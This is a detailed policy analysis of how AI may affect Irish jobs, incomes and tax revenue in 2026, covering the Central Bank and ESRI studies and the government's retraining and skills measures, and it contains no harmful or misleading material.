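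In the technical paper, Yadav and colleagues stressed the importance of retraining, especially retraining "supporting digital skill acquisition". That concerns what people should learn, while the article's recommendation is about who should get help. The two priorities are compatible for a clerk who wants to become a data analyst, but less so for a 58-year-old telephone salesperson, whose most realistic next job may be in care work or driving and require very little extra digital training.

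Neither abstract reports a test of a training programme. The evidence shows that people move less often between occupations with different skills, which suggests retraining could help, but it does not show whether courses get people into new jobs.

### How the Central Bank presented it

The main points of the Central Bank's press release on 26 March covered energy prices, growth and inflation, and did not include the article. The Bulletin's Comment cites the article to support its own milder statement about policy, but omits the 14 per cent figure and the word "retraining".

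Kelly gave the subject more prominence in a short video. He first recommended a broader tax base, investment in infrastructure and saving windfall corporation tax. He then turned to modernising the economy, where he cited the one-in-seven figure and called for more firms to adopt AI and for better digital skills across the whole workforce.

This policy differs from the article's targeted help for the workers with most to lose, although the two are compatible. Adoption could raise productivity and pay, and workers with better digital skills would have more of the skills needed in the occupations that are hiring. But an employer that adopts AI sooner may also need fewer clerks sooner. Kelly's message included no specific support for the one in seven.

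Targeted training also fits the Central Bank's wider advice on public spending better than a programme for everyone would. The bank forecast that the government's underlying deficit, which excludes excess corporation tax, would double from 2.2 per cent of modified national income in 2025 to 4.4 per cent in 2028, and urged ministers to reduce it. A €100 million training budget would provide about €250 for each of the 395,000 workers in the article's at-risk group, or about €35 for each person at work in Ireland.

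## April 2026: estimates of job losses, incomes and tax revenue

The Central Bank article was mainly about whether workers could move to other occupations. Two weeks later, on 9 April, the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) and the Department of Finance published *Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, a study of how household incomes and public revenue would change if workers lost their jobs to AI and didn't find new ones. Doorley and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI eliminates 7 per cent of jobs and raises the pay of everyone still working. In the simulation, average household income fell, with the largest losses among middle- and high-income households, and inequality rose moderately.

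The researchers assumed the 7 per cent loss as an input to their model, so the study is not evidence that Ireland will lose that many jobs. Much of the coverage gave a different impression. The Journal's *One in 14 Irish jobs could be taken by AI soon* presented the figure as an ESRI estimate, and The Irish Times' *AI revolution to have severe effect on Irish economy* (2026) called the study the clearest sign yet of profound change. The ESRI's press release, *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, encouraged this reading by listing among the findings that AI adoption "is likely to lead to job losses", although the researchers had assumed those losses.

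ThinkBusiness' *Will AI use in Irish firms lead to job losses* converted the 7 per cent into "close to 200,000 jobs". That is correct for the 2.8 million people at work in 2025, but the study's table of occupations covers only 2.12 million workers, and 7 per cent of that is about 148,000.

### Where the 7 per cent comes from

The figure comes from a March 2023 estimate by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the US investment bank Goldman Sachs of how much work generative AI could automate. They judged that it could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O\*NET, the US occupational database, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. A task at that level is about as hard as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of American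 work.

To get from tasks to jobs, they assumed "for illustration" that AI would replace workers wherever it could do at least half of a job, and would help them where it could do between 10 and 49 per cent. On that assumption, AI would replace 7 per cent of American workers, help 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected. In most of the exposed occupations, AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work, so a somewhat lower cut-off could have added many jobs to the 7 per cent.

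Hatzius and colleagues expected the effects to take ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI. They also expected most displaced workers to find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. Doorley and colleagues assumed that all the job losses happened at once and that nobody found a new job. At the launch, Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) therefore described the scenario in *AI & income inequality in Ireland* as a short-term shock before people move between jobs, and as an "upper bound".

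Their assumption about pay comes from the same report. Hatzius and colleagues had collected five studies of firms that adopted AI, and found that it raised the annual growth of output per worker by a median of 2.6 percentage points. Doorley and colleagues turned this into a single pay rise averaging 2.6 per cent. If output per worker grew by an extra 2.6 per cent a year for ten years, the gain would compound to 29 per cent. The Irish scenario therefore combines ten years of job losses with one year of productivity growth, which makes it much more pessimistic than the report it draws on. The size of the difference depends on how much of the extra output firms would pass on in wages.

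Seven per cent is a relatively high estimate of job losses, but it isn't an upper bound. Doorley and colleagues compare it with an employment effect of 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, which they attribute to the American economist Daron Acemoglu. But *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives a range of 0.93 to 1.16 per cent for the growth in US GDP that AI would cause over ten years. A closer comparison is Acemoglu's estimate that AI will affect 4.6 per cent of work in that time, including work where it helps people, which is still below 7 per cent. However, losses could exceed 7 per cent because AI has become much more capable since Hatzius and colleagues set their limit on the difficulty of tasks in 2023. Doorley and colleagues themselves also tested losses of up to 10 per cent.

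### Spreading the losses across occupations

The simulation starts with the 2022 Survey on Income and Living Conditions, which records the work, income and family circumstances of a representative sample of Irish households. Doorley and colleagues scaled incomes up to 2025 levels. They divided occupations into 39 groups and gave each an average score on C-AIOE, the index of exposure to AI adjusted for complementarity. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 for health professionals to 3.83 for general and keyboard clerks.

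Each group loses jobs in proportion to its score:

share of jobs lost = 7 per cent × group's score ÷ average score

The average score, weighted by employment, is about 1.48. Keyboard clerks therefore lose 7 × 3.83 ÷ 1.48, or about 18 per cent of their jobs. ICT professionals, with a score of 2.90, lose 13.7 per cent. These rates are proportional to the assumed total loss, so if the total were 3.5 per cent instead of 7, the clerks would lose 9 per cent. The figures for each occupation only divide up the assumed total, although The Journal reported them as projections.

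The estimate that health professionals lose no jobs also results from the method, which rescaled their score from 3.73 to zero. Keyboard clerks scored 5.67 before the rescaling. If Doorley and colleagues had divided the same total losses in proportion to the original scores, health professionals would have lost about 6 per cent of their jobs and the clerks about 9 per cent. Neither version is correct, because an index that only ranks occupations has no natural zero, but most of the estimated gap between the two groups comes from where Doorley and colleagues set the zero.

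### Professionals lose more jobs, but clerks are at greater risk

ESRI described the losses as concentrated among highly educated workers. The table adds up the study's figures for the 39 groups into broader categories.

| Occupations | Workers | Jobs lost | Share of jobs lost, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 189,000 | 8,000 | 4.4 |
| Professionals | 586,000 | 45,000 | 7.6 |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 281,000 | 24,000 | 8.6 |
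| Clerical support workers | 178,000 | 27,000 | 15.0 |
| Service and sales workers | 342,000 | 22,000 | 6.5 |
| Farm, craft, machine and elementary work | 544,000 | 22,000 | 4.0 |
| All | 2,120,000 | 148,000 | 7.0 |

Professionals lose the most jobs mainly because there are so many of them. Their rate of loss is barely above average, while the rate for clerical workers is twice as high. Clerical workers hold 8 per cent of the jobs but account for 18 per cent of the losses, which is consistent with the earlier Irish research that found clerical work especially vulnerable.

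Estimated job losses also vary widely among professionals, with business and administration professionals losing 11.4 per cent of their jobs and teachers 5.3 per cent. Chief executives and senior officials, the best-paid group in the data, lose only 2.5 per cent. The Irish Times wrote that AI would hammer the most educated workers in top-paying jobs, which is roughly true of software developers but not of this group.

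Doorley and colleagues write that customer-facing roles carry little risk of replacement, but in their simulation customer services clerks lose 14.6 per cent of their jobs. RTÉ's *AI adoption among Irish firms likely to lead to job losses* repeated the claim. It fits personal care better, where 5.4 per cent of jobs are lost.

The simulation also can't show whether young people would suffer most. It randomly selects which workers lose their jobs within each occupational group, so a trainee accountant faces the same risk as a partner in the same group. Doorley and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced workers may be more vulnerable, but the simulation reflects this only to the extent that these workers are in different occupations from older people.

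### Following one couple through the calculation

Household income depends on who lives together as well as on what each person earns. For example, a couple might be an ICT professional and a keyboard clerk who each earn the median salary for their occupation in the study's data. The ICT professional would earn €58,940 and have a 13.7 per cent chance of losing their job, and the clerk would earn €36,644 and have an 18 per cent chance.

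For simplicity, the table gives each partner the same 2.6 per cent pay rise if they stay in work. This is the average rise used by Doorley and colleagues, who gave larger rises to occupations with higher complementarity.

| Outcome | Chance | Change in the couple's yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their jobs | 71 per cent | +€2,500 |
| Only the clerk loses their job | 16 per cent | −€35,100 |
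| Only the ICT professional loses their job | 11 per cent | −€58,000 |
| Both lose their jobs | 2 per cent | −€95,600 |

Across these outcomes, the couple would lose an average of about €12,600, or 13 per cent of their pay. Higher returns on savings would offset little of this loss. Doorley and colleagues raised the yearly return on savings and investments from 1.005 to 1.405 per cent, so €50,000 in savings would earn the couple about €700 instead of €500.

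The last step applies the 2025 tax and welfare rules using SWITCH, ESRI's model of the Irish system. It treats people who lose their jobs as having been out of work for more than nine months, and so as having used up the unemployment benefit they earned through social insurance contributions. Any further support depends largely on a means test, so a clerk whose partner still earns almost €59,000 would probably get little, though the couple would pay less tax.

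For households near the top of the income distribution, lower taxes and higher benefits offset about half the loss. If the same were true for this couple, they would be about €6,000 worse off on average. But few such couples would lose close to that amount, because seven in ten would gain a little and the rest would lose a great deal.

The simulation leaves out Pay-Related Benefit, a new payment for people who lose their jobs. Doorley and colleagues note that the benefit could reduce the losses of workers who are briefly unemployed.

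### Why inequality rises when the rich lose more

Doorley and colleagues sorted people into ten equal groups by household income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size. In the poorest tenth, 0.7 per cent of people lost their jobs, compared with 5.3 per cent in the richest. These are shares of everyone, including children and pensioners, and the gap is wide partly because poorer households have fewer workers. The clerk in the example also earns a modest salary but counts towards the losses of a high-income household. The study can therefore find that clerks are most at risk even though better-off households lose most.

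Before taxes and benefits, the loss was 1 per cent of disposable income in the poorest tenth and was largest in the second-richest tenth, at 6 per cent. The richest tenth lost a little less because its members own most of the country's financial assets. Taxes and benefits offset almost all of the loss in the two poorest tenths and about half of it at the top, so the second-richest tenth ended up with around 3 per cent less to spend.

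People who kept their jobs received similar pay rises across the distribution, of between 2.2 and 2.8 per cent. Capital income rose by about 2 per cent in the poorest households and almost 30 per cent in the richest tenth. Everyone received the same increase in the rate of return, so the difference presumably arises because poorer groups get a larger share of their capital income from rent, which Doorley and colleagues left unchanged.

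The paper tests how much the choice of occupations matters by spreading the same job losses and pay rises evenly across all occupations. High-income households then lose less than in the main scenario, so exposure to AI explains part of the pattern. Allocating the job losses with an index developed at the European Commission instead of C-AIOE hardly changes the results by income group. This makes the pattern more credible, but it is not evidence that total losses would be anywhere near 7 per cent.

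Inequality rose in every scenario on the Gini index, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one household has all of it. It rose even though richer groups lost a larger share of their income on average, because household incomes within each group moved further apart.

Suppose two households have incomes of €20,000 a year and two have €80,000. One of the richer pair loses a job and drops to €30,000, while the other gets a pay rise to €82,000. The richer pair's average income falls from €80,000 to €56,000, which narrows the gap with the poorer pair. But the Gini index rises from 30 to 32, because three of the four households now have €30,000 or less and one is far ahead.

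Across the study's scenarios, the increase ranged from 0.3 points, when only capital income changed, to 1.2 points, when job losses were heavy and pay rises large. Doorley and colleagues call this moderate, and ThinkBusiness was wrong to report "rapid increases". The real effect could be somewhat larger, because household surveys miss much of the income of the richest 1 per cent, who own many shares.

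The state provides this cushioning after people have lost income. *The State We Are In* (2026), a report by the Dublin think tank TASC, criticises Ireland for relying on taxes and welfare to compensate for inequality rather than dealing with its causes, and argues that the country could distribute the gains from AI properly from the outset. In the simulation, the tax and welfare system protected the poorest households well from a fall in earnings, but inequality still rose in every scenario.

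### From a 14 per cent gain in revenue to a loss of almost a quarter

Because there is so little evidence on AI's effects, Doorley and colleagues ran 50 scenarios around the main one, with job losses of up to 10 per cent and pay rises of up to 5 per cent. The richest third of households lost 6 per cent of their disposable income when 10 per cent of jobs were lost and pay didn't rise, and gained 4 per cent when pay rose by 5 per cent and no jobs were lost. When job losses and pay rises were moderate and of similar size, average income didn't change. High-income households were more affected than low-income ones in every case.

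The results for public revenue varied even more. Net revenue, meaning income tax and social insurance contributions minus welfare payments, rose by 14 per cent in the best case and fell by almost a quarter in the worst. It is much smaller than the government's total income, so a given change is a larger percentage of it. For example, if a government collects €50 billion in income tax and social insurance and spends €20 billion on welfare, its net revenue is €30 billion. If unemployment then cuts tax receipts by €5 billion and adds €2 billion to welfare spending, net revenue falls by €7 billion, or 23 per cent, even though tax receipts fall by only 10 per cent.

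Ireland's progressive income tax makes revenue especially sensitive to the kind of job losses in the study. The state loses far more tax when an ICT professional becomes unemployed than when a shop assistant does. Progressive tax also protects the ICT professional's household, since much of the lost salary would have gone in tax anyway. Doorley and colleagues warn that a lasting fall in revenue could limit what the state can afford to pay in welfare.

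The calculation leaves out corporation tax and VAT. If AI made companies more profitable, higher corporation tax receipts could offset some of the lost revenue, but VAT receipts would probably fall if unemployed people spent less. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI creates. Nor does it include the effects of displaced professionals competing for other people's jobs or spending less on restaurants and childcare. These effects could hurt workers with less education, who are relatively safe in the simulation.

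Doorley and colleagues see the wide range of results as an argument for spending on training, since the public finances do much better if people keep working and use AI productively. The simulation shows how much money is at stake, but it doesn't include a training programme, so it can't show how much of the loss training would prevent. In October, two days after the budget speech, The Irish Times' *Will AI kill our rosy jobs growth forecasts?* (2026) reported that the Department of Finance had pointed to risks to employment from AI "over the medium-term".

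### If income shifts from workers to owners

Doorley and colleagues also worry that if firms use software for work they used to pay people to do, some of the country's income will shift from workers to the owners of companies and other assets. This shift would be slower than any rise in unemployment but could outlast it. Acemoglu likewise predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income in the United States, although he expects it to have only modest effects on growth.

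This would be awkward for Ireland because it taxes work much more heavily than wealth. Income tax was expected to provide 34 per cent of tax revenue in 2025, corporation tax 32 per cent, taxes on consumption 29 per cent, and taxes on wealth and capital only 5 per cent. Doorley and colleagues therefore argue for a broader tax base, particularly through higher taxes on wealth and capital.

Corporation tax complicates the argument because it also taxes owners' income. If an Irish insurer replaced ten clerks with an AI system, the state would lose their income tax but collect corporation tax on any increase in the insurer's profits. The amount it recovered would depend on where the savings went. Some would go to the AI supplier, which might pay its taxes in another country. Ireland's corporation tax revenue already depends on a few multinationals. Dividends to foreign shareholders would add little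 to Irish household income.

The simulation doesn't measure such a shift. Its 0.4 percentage point increase in the return on savings is another assumption, and it applies equally to a deposit account and to shares in an AI company. Doorley and colleagues recommend using a more detailed survey of household wealth to study the effects on different assets. They also say AI could eventually raise productivity enough to increase both wages and income tax receipts.

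## April to December 2026: proposals and measures to help workers

Doorley and colleagues had shown how much tax revenue the state could lose if displaced workers stayed out of work. During 2026 the government responded with a strategy, public campaigns and, in October, €150 million for AI skills over three years. Most of this support is for workers in general. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder had recommended targeted retraining in March, but the closest proposal to that came from a political party and was not a funded scheme.

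### A strategy, a council report and a Cabinet decision

The government had begun planning before the Central Bank article appeared. On 18 February it published the *National Digital & AI Strategy 2030*, prepared by the Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister's department). *Empower* (2026), the department's summary of the skills chapter, includes a commitment to help workers through "potential job displacement" with accessible retraining. To do this, the government planned a National Skills Observatory to study the labour market and find gaps in training, an online platform for AI skills with a nationwide campaign to promote it, and a "roadmap" for future technology skills. The summary gives no budget, number of places or start date for any of them.

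The strategy could also put some clerical jobs at risk. Its 90 actions include digitalising all key public services by 2030, with people using 90 per cent of them online, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government publishes new digital AI strategy*. Public bodies employ many people to process forms and answer routine questions, so the state may need fewer of the workers it has promised to help, though the strategy includes AI training for the public sector.

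Newstalk's *The looming worker displacement due to artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 20 February that a confidential Cabinet memo had warned ministers of job displacement, with women and younger employees more likely to be exposed.

In April 2026 the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Taoiseach, published *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society*, a broad study of how Ireland should use and govern AI. The report's main proposal on skills is to treat AI literacy as "national infrastructure", meaning that leaders, workers and citizens should all understand what AI systems can't do, be able to interpret their outputs and have a say in how organisations use them.

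This kind of literacy helps people use AI better, but it doesn't retrain them for other jobs. If an employer needs two payroll clerks instead of five, three of them will have to find other work, and knowing how to spot a chatbot's mistakes won't qualify them for much of it.

NESC's case for "anticipatory governance" is more useful for retraining policy. Under this approach, policymakers build forecasting, scenarios and continuous monitoring into a policy and adjust it as evidence comes in. For example, a training agency could fund a course in payroll software and check a year later whether graduates had found work or whether AI had taken over those tasks too. This seems wiser than fixing a list of eligible jobs for several years, since exposure indexes disagree about which occupations are most at risk.

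On 28 April the Cabinet approved an office to coordinate the response to AI, along with public campaigns to help businesses and society adapt, according to FoxxeLabs' *Ireland's Workforce Reckoning*. This website is a weak source for a Cabinet decision. It also says most Irish employment is in "high-risk occupations", although the 63 per cent it refers to includes the 33 per cent whom AI is more likely to help. If its account is right, the Cabinet had approved coordination and publicity by the end of April, but no new training.

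On 25 May the Social Democrats, an opposition party, said that the software company Oracle planned to cut around 150 jobs in Ireland, 15 per cent of its staff there, and had directly linked the changes to AI. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, had said the government would help redundant workers find new jobs, but the party complained in *IMF report on AI's effect on jobs reaffirms Government needs a plan* (2026) that no minister had explained how.

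### A training fund with €1.8 billion unspent

Much of the argument about money was over the National Training Fund. Employers pay for it through a levy of 1 per cent of their employees' earnings, which the state collects with social insurance. For the keyboard clerk on €36,644 in the ESRI study, that is about €366 a year. The state had collected more than it spent, leaving a surplus of about €1.8 billion by 2026.

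The surplus is already in the state's accounts, so using it adds to public spending in the year the state pays for the courses, even though employers paid the levy earlier. This gives a government trying to limit spending growth a reason to leave the surplus alone. In August, The Irish Times' *Government hides behind ‘fiscal rules’ in holding back AI skills investment* (2026) attacked this reasoning and called the fund, which it put at €2 billion, a "war chest" for AI that the state was failing to use.

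The government had already decided to release part of the surplus, though mostly for other purposes. The Department of Further and Higher Education's *Minister Lawless receives approval from Oireachtas for National Training Fund (Amendment) Bill* describes a €1.5 billion package for colleges and training from 2025 to 2030, including €885 million for running costs. The package includes a €150 million increase in higher education funding by 2030, which is separate from the €150 million for AI skills announced in October.

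A political party and two business groups wanted more of the fund spent on AI. The Social Democrats' *Government must get ahead of AI threat to jobs* (2026), published the same day as the ESRI study, called for the surplus to be spent on retraining workers likely to lose their jobs to AI. In June the Employment and Recruitment Federation, which represents recruitment agencies, proposed using the surplus to set up a National AI Academy. Ibec, the main employers' group, asked for €125 million to expand existing training schemes.

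The budget of 6 October gave them part of what they wanted. Kitson (2026) reported in *Recruiters welcome Budget investment for AI skills* that the government allocated €150 million from the fund over three years to reskill and upskill workers for AI. That is about 8 per cent of the surplus. The budget also funded the new AI Office to promote AI literacy and adoption, and Local Enterprise Offices to support small firms, according to Kitson (2026) in *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption*. Neither article gives the number of training places, the eligibility rules or a start date for courses.

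The sum is modest for the number of people who might need it. It comes to about €127 a year for each of the roughly 395,000 workers in the Central Bank article's at-risk group, or about €18 a year for each person at work. If the average course cost €5,000, the full €150 million would pay for 30,000 places, enough for one at-risk worker in thirteen. The fund's usefulness therefore depends heavily on who qualifies, not just on its total size.

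### General support rather than targeted help

In February the Department of Finance had called for proactive policies to support workers in sectors exposed to AI. By the end of the year, most of the government's measures were open to everyone or aimed at groups it had chosen for reasons other than exposure to AI.

The most ambitious measure is AIReady.ie, which aims to teach AI skills to one million people. In June, James Lawless, the further and higher education minister, pointed to it and to extra money for micro-credentials (short courses that lead to a certificate) at a government meeting on AI and the workforce, according to Dublin Chamber's *Minister Lawless Warns Ireland at a “Critical Moment” for AI Skills* (2026). One million people is equivalent to 35 per cent of those at work. If all of them were workers, and at-risk workers joined at the same rate as everyone else, about 140,000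 at-risk workers would take part and 255,000 would not. People who already like using AI are probably more likely to sign up, so the number of at-risk workers taking part could be lower.

Lawless also wanted training to match "real workforce needs", according to the Department of Further and Higher Education's *Minister Lawless warns Ireland at critical moment in AI skills race*. But employers' needs can differ from those of displaced workers. An employer may need an engineer who can build AI systems, while a clerk replaced by such a system needs a way into another occupation.

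Some of these clerks could get help from older schemes such as Springboard+, which subsidises college courses, and Skills to Advance, which trains people already in work. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Ireland National Digital Decade Strategic Roadmap* lists both and puts particular emphasis on women in ICT careers, older adults, people with few skills and those at risk of digital exclusion. A 42-year-old accounts clerk who has used spreadsheets for twenty years may belong to none of these groups, even though that job is among those most at risk.

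Skillnet Ireland, the state agency for workforce training, works through national programmes and 70 business networks. It was to receive €54.2 million of public money in 2026 and up to €26 million from companies, according to Hotel and Restaurant Times' *Skillnet Ireland to invest €80m in workforce development for businesses in 2026* (2025). Training that companies help pay for suits workers whose employers want to keep them, but it is less useful to a clerk whose post is about to be cut, because the employer has little reason to pay for training that will benefit another company.

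The government's new employment strategy, Pathways to Work, has a different priority. Launching it in November, ministers promised more support for marginalised groups and fewer barriers for businesses that want to hire, according to The Irish Times' *Marginalised groups to get more job market supports* (2026). That is a reasonable use of public money, since people who have been out of work for years generally need more help than someone who has just left an office job. But it means the two groups may compete for the same advisers and courses.

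Fianna Fáil's *Policy Proposed to Government for the Retraining of Workers Displaced by AI* proposes a national pilot scheme in the sectors most exposed to displacement, which is the closest match to the March recommendation. The party, which is part of the government, proposes starting where the evidence of disruption is strongest and expanding as more evidence appears. It argues that early help preserves tax revenue and keeps experienced people in work.

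The proposal cites a programme in Singapore that trained 80,000 workers and raised productivity in the sector by 12 per cent. Neither figure measures whether workers at risk kept their jobs or found new ones. Output per worker would rise by 12 per cent if a sector produced the same amount with about 11 per cent fewer people. The pilot would select workers by sector, so it could miss clerks in hospitals and factories.

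The table compares the main measures and proposals.

| Measure or proposal | Money | Intended for | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI skills money from the National Training Fund | €150 million over three years | workers in general | announced in October |
| AIReady.ie | | one million people | government initiative by June |
| Skillnet Ireland | €54.2 million, plus up to €26 million from companies | businesses and their staff | funded for 2026 |
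| National Skills Observatory | | policymakers and training providers | planned in February |
| National AI Academy | from the fund's surplus | workers and employers | proposed by recruiters |
| Retraining pilot | | workers in the most exposed sectors | proposed by Fianna Fáil |

The recruiters came closer than the government to identifying the right occupations. Siobhan Kinsella, the federation's president, wanted the €150 million to reach administration, customer service and finance, where she said AI was already changing daily work. Recruitment agencies have a commercial interest in a supply of trained candidates, but her list fits the Irish exposure studies well, except that finance also includes many workers AI is likely to help.

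Ministers could still target the money when they write the rules, for instance by reserving half the places for clerical and customer service workers in any sector.

### Does retraining work?

The Central Bank research on mobility made retraining look promising, but a course helps only if people do better than they would have without it. Suppose 1,000 payroll clerks take a €5,000 course and 600 are in work a year later. If 500 of 1,000 similar clerks found work without the course, it put 100 more people in work, at a cost of €50,000 each. If 40 of those 100 took jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got, only 60 more people are in work overall, and the cost rises to about €83,000 each.

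Irish evaluations have given mixed results. In 2015 the ESRI examined the Back to Education Allowance, which provides an income for people on welfare who return to full-time study. It found that jobseekers who started courses in 2008 were less likely to have moved into work several years later than similar people who did not. Another ESRI study, of state training for unemployed people, found that over about two years, people who took courses became less likely to be unemployed than those who didn't. The strongest effects came from job-search help and from courses in medium- to high-level skills, while results for low-level courses were less consistent.

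The difference may partly reflect how long people were out of the job market. Full-time students gain no recent work experience and have less time to look for a job, so a long course has to improve their prospects a lot to compensate. Those who began studying in 2008 also did so as the Irish economy was collapsing. On this evidence, short courses aimed at particular jobs seem more likely to help workers than several years in college, although the results come from a different period and from people who chose to enrol. Even when researchers match participants to others of the same age and education, they can't easily account for differences in motivation.

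These findings provide little evidence about experienced office workers. The people in both studies were already unemployed, whereas retraining for AI could begin while a clerk still has a job. A clerk with twenty years of unbroken work has contacts and a good record, and should find another job more easily than many people in those studies did. But the clerk may have to take a bigger pay cut to start again. Neither study tested whether a course in AI or data analysis would help someone whose old occupation is shrinking.

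The number of suitable jobs is another limit. In September an expert group estimated that Ireland would need almost 50,000 more digital specialists by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *Almost 50,000 more digital specialists needed by 2030, agency says* (2026). That is about one post for every eight workers in the Central Bank article's at-risk group. Those posts might be enough if only one in eight lost their jobs, but graduates and immigrants will want them too. Burke said that advanced skills in AI, cybersecurity and software engineering would be increasingly vital, and few payroll clerks could acquire those in a short course. Many would have better prospects in jobs closer to their own, such as personnel work.

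The government could test whether training courses help workers. If a course has more qualified applicants than places, the training agency could select among them by lottery and use payroll tax records to compare employment and pay two years later between those who got a place and those who did not. This would add little cost and show the course's effect much more clearly than counting certificates. It would not show whether graduates had taken jobs from others, which would require comparing areas with more and fewer training places.

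### Unions want a say before jobs go

Retraining usually helps workers after an employer has decided how to use AI. Unions want to influence that decision. The Financial Services Union, which represents bank and insurance staff, worked with the think tank TASC on a survey of more than 600 finance workers. In TASC's *Accounting for Workers in the Age of AI* (2025), 88 per cent of respondents expected AI to displace jobs and 60 per cent felt less secure than they had five years earlier. Among those who used AI regularly, 79 per cent said it had improved their performance. The results aren't purely Irish, because respondents included people in Northern Ireland and Great Britain, and workers' fears about their jobs don't reliably predict job losses.

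The answers about training are more useful, because workers know what their employers have offered them. Only 15 per cent had seen a workplace scheme to teach them how to use AI, according to Newell's report for the union, *Artificial Intelligence*. More than 40 per cent said their employer had offered no training and had no plans to, and 31 per cent didn't know whether any was available. 28 per cent felt ready to use AI tools in their daily work. If finance is one of the sectors where demand for AI skills is strongest, workers in other sectors may well have been offered even less.

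Newell recommends that employers consult workers before introducing AI, assess its effects on jobs and include staff representatives on committees that oversee it. Employers and unions would also negotiate agreements that protect jobs, provide redundancy protections and make retraining legally binding. An independent process would settle disputes. Among workers, 87 per cent agreed with the general idea that employers should protect them from displacement by AI.

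Consulting workers early makes sense because staff know which parts of a job software can't do, and because a bank that warns its clerks a year ahead can move some of them into other roles. Newell cites a 2023 OECD survey in which over 60 per cent of financial employers in Ireland had consulted workers or their representatives about new technology, compared with an average of 43 per cent. Workers at firms that consulted were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and conditions. That doesn't prove consultation caused the improvement, since firms that consult their staff may treat them better in other ways.

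Job guarantees protect workers better than a promise of training does, but they mainly protect people who already have jobs. If a bank agrees not to dismiss any clerks and AI reduces the work by a fifth, it can still shrink its staff by not replacing those who leave. Young people would then find it harder to get hired, and weak entry-level hiring is already the main concern in the Irish data. The guarantees also would not protect a clerk at a small firm without a union.

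TASC itself considered public action to protect jobs unlikely, given the government's priorities for AI. The skills summary of the strategy published eight months later supports this view, as its commitments are to training, education and public debate.

### Employers want faster adoption and control of the money

Business groups worry instead that Irish firms will fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly. In a survey by Digital Business Ireland, which represents online businesses, 68 per cent of firms called a lack of skills and training a key barrier to using AI. The group welcomed the €150 million because it could help firms adopt the technology, and asked for bigger vouchers and tax allowances for digital investment. Ibec also wanted a €10,000 AI training voucher for small and medium-sized firms.

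Training staff to use AI can protect jobs. It may help a small accountancy practice win clients rather than lose them to a larger rival. But the same course could teach a manager how to have one clerk do the work of three. Both uses would count as AI upskilling, so the number of people trained would not show how many had kept their jobs.

Ibec also proposed a "use it or lose it" rule for the National Training Fund. When the surplus reached a cap, the state would suspend the levy so that employers could invest in training directly. Firms know which skills they need, and it is hard to justify collecting a training levy that nobody spends on training. However, nothing in Ibec's summary of the rule would oblige firms to spend the savings on staff. In November, 48 per cent of organisations in a Learnovate Centre survey were not proactively addressing skills gaps, according to *Half of Irish businesses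 failing to address skills gaps* (Kitson, 2026). Workers at those organisations could lose most from a suspension.

The recruiters wanted a single academy because small firms often don't know where to start. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has required employers that use AI to make sure their staff understand it well enough. Kinsella feared that if the government spread the money over a dozen little-known schemes, "it will be spent and nothing will change". A single provider would be easier to find, but it would be tempting to offer everyone the same course.

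### Income while people retrain or look for work

Income support has an advantage over retraining and job guarantees because the state doesn't have to predict which occupations AI will affect. Anyone who loses a job can claim it, whatever the cause. Income support also gives people time to look for work that uses their skills. A clerk with rent due next month may take the first shop job available, and the Central Bank's research suggests it can be hard to move on from such jobs.

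Ireland strengthened this protection in March 2025 with Pay-Related Benefit. At its initial rates, people with at least five years of social insurance contributions received 60 per cent of their previous pay for three months, up to €450 a week, and lower amounts for the next six months. The keyboard clerk on €36,644 would get about €420 a week at first and €300 by the seventh month. The payment lasts nine months, long enough for a short course and a job search but not for a degree.

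The October budget also raised the main welfare payments by €10 a week. AONTAS, the national adult learning organisation, considered this far too little for people who depend on welfare while they study. Thompson (2026) argued in AONTAS's response, *What does Budget 2027 mean for adult and community education?*, that most of the new help went to university students. The vast majority of people in further education and training, where many adults take vocational courses, would not benefit from the increases in student grants.

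AONTAS had asked for a €5.56 million hardship fund for these learners, similar to one that university students already have. The budget didn't include it, although it would have cost about a ninth of what the government plans to spend on AI skills in an average year. AONTAS also identified housing and affordable childcare as major obstacles. Without childcare, a clerk with two small children could be unable to attend even a free AI course.

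## June to December 2026: what later jobs data show

Ireland's need for retraining and income support depends on whether people are losing work. National totals showed little sign of job losses by the end of 2026. Employment was growing, and unemployment was almost the same as a year earlier. Hiring of junior staff was weaker, most clearly in software and data work, but the Irish evidence published from June onwards doesn't isolate AI as the cause. Some of that evidence also looks contradictory, because employment counts, job advertisements, opinion surveys and forecasts measure very different things.

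### Employment recovered after a weak start

In its June Bulletin, the Central Bank of Ireland reported that employment in the first quarter of 2026 was no higher than a year earlier, according to the Labour Force Survey. Job postings were still declining and unemployment had edged up. Yet modified domestic demand had grown by 4.3 per cent. Spending was rising without more people at work partly because imported hardware for AI and data centres had come to make up more than half of modified investment in machinery and equipment. This hardware counts as investment in Ireland even though the people who build it work abroad.

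Job growth then returned. Employment in the second quarter was 21,200, or 0.8 per cent, higher than a year before, according to The Irish Times' *Irish labour force nears 3m as employment continues to rise* (2026). For the third quarter, the Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported growth of 2.1 per cent, to 2,884,100 people, in its *Labour Force Survey Quarter 3 2026* (2026). That increase of about 59,000 people was slightly faster than the Central Bank had forecast in March. The number of unemployed people fell by 3.1 per cent, to 150,700.

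The survey may have exaggerated the first-quarter weakness by chance. The Central Bank noted that payroll records showed a milder slowdown. According to the CSO's *Employment Trends in Ireland*, the survey samples 32,500 households every three months, or roughly one in sixty. That is enough to estimate a national total reliably, but not the size of a small group. Even if every household took part, about 500 people would represent 30,000 young technology workers, and chance could easily make the estimate 9 per cent too high or too low.

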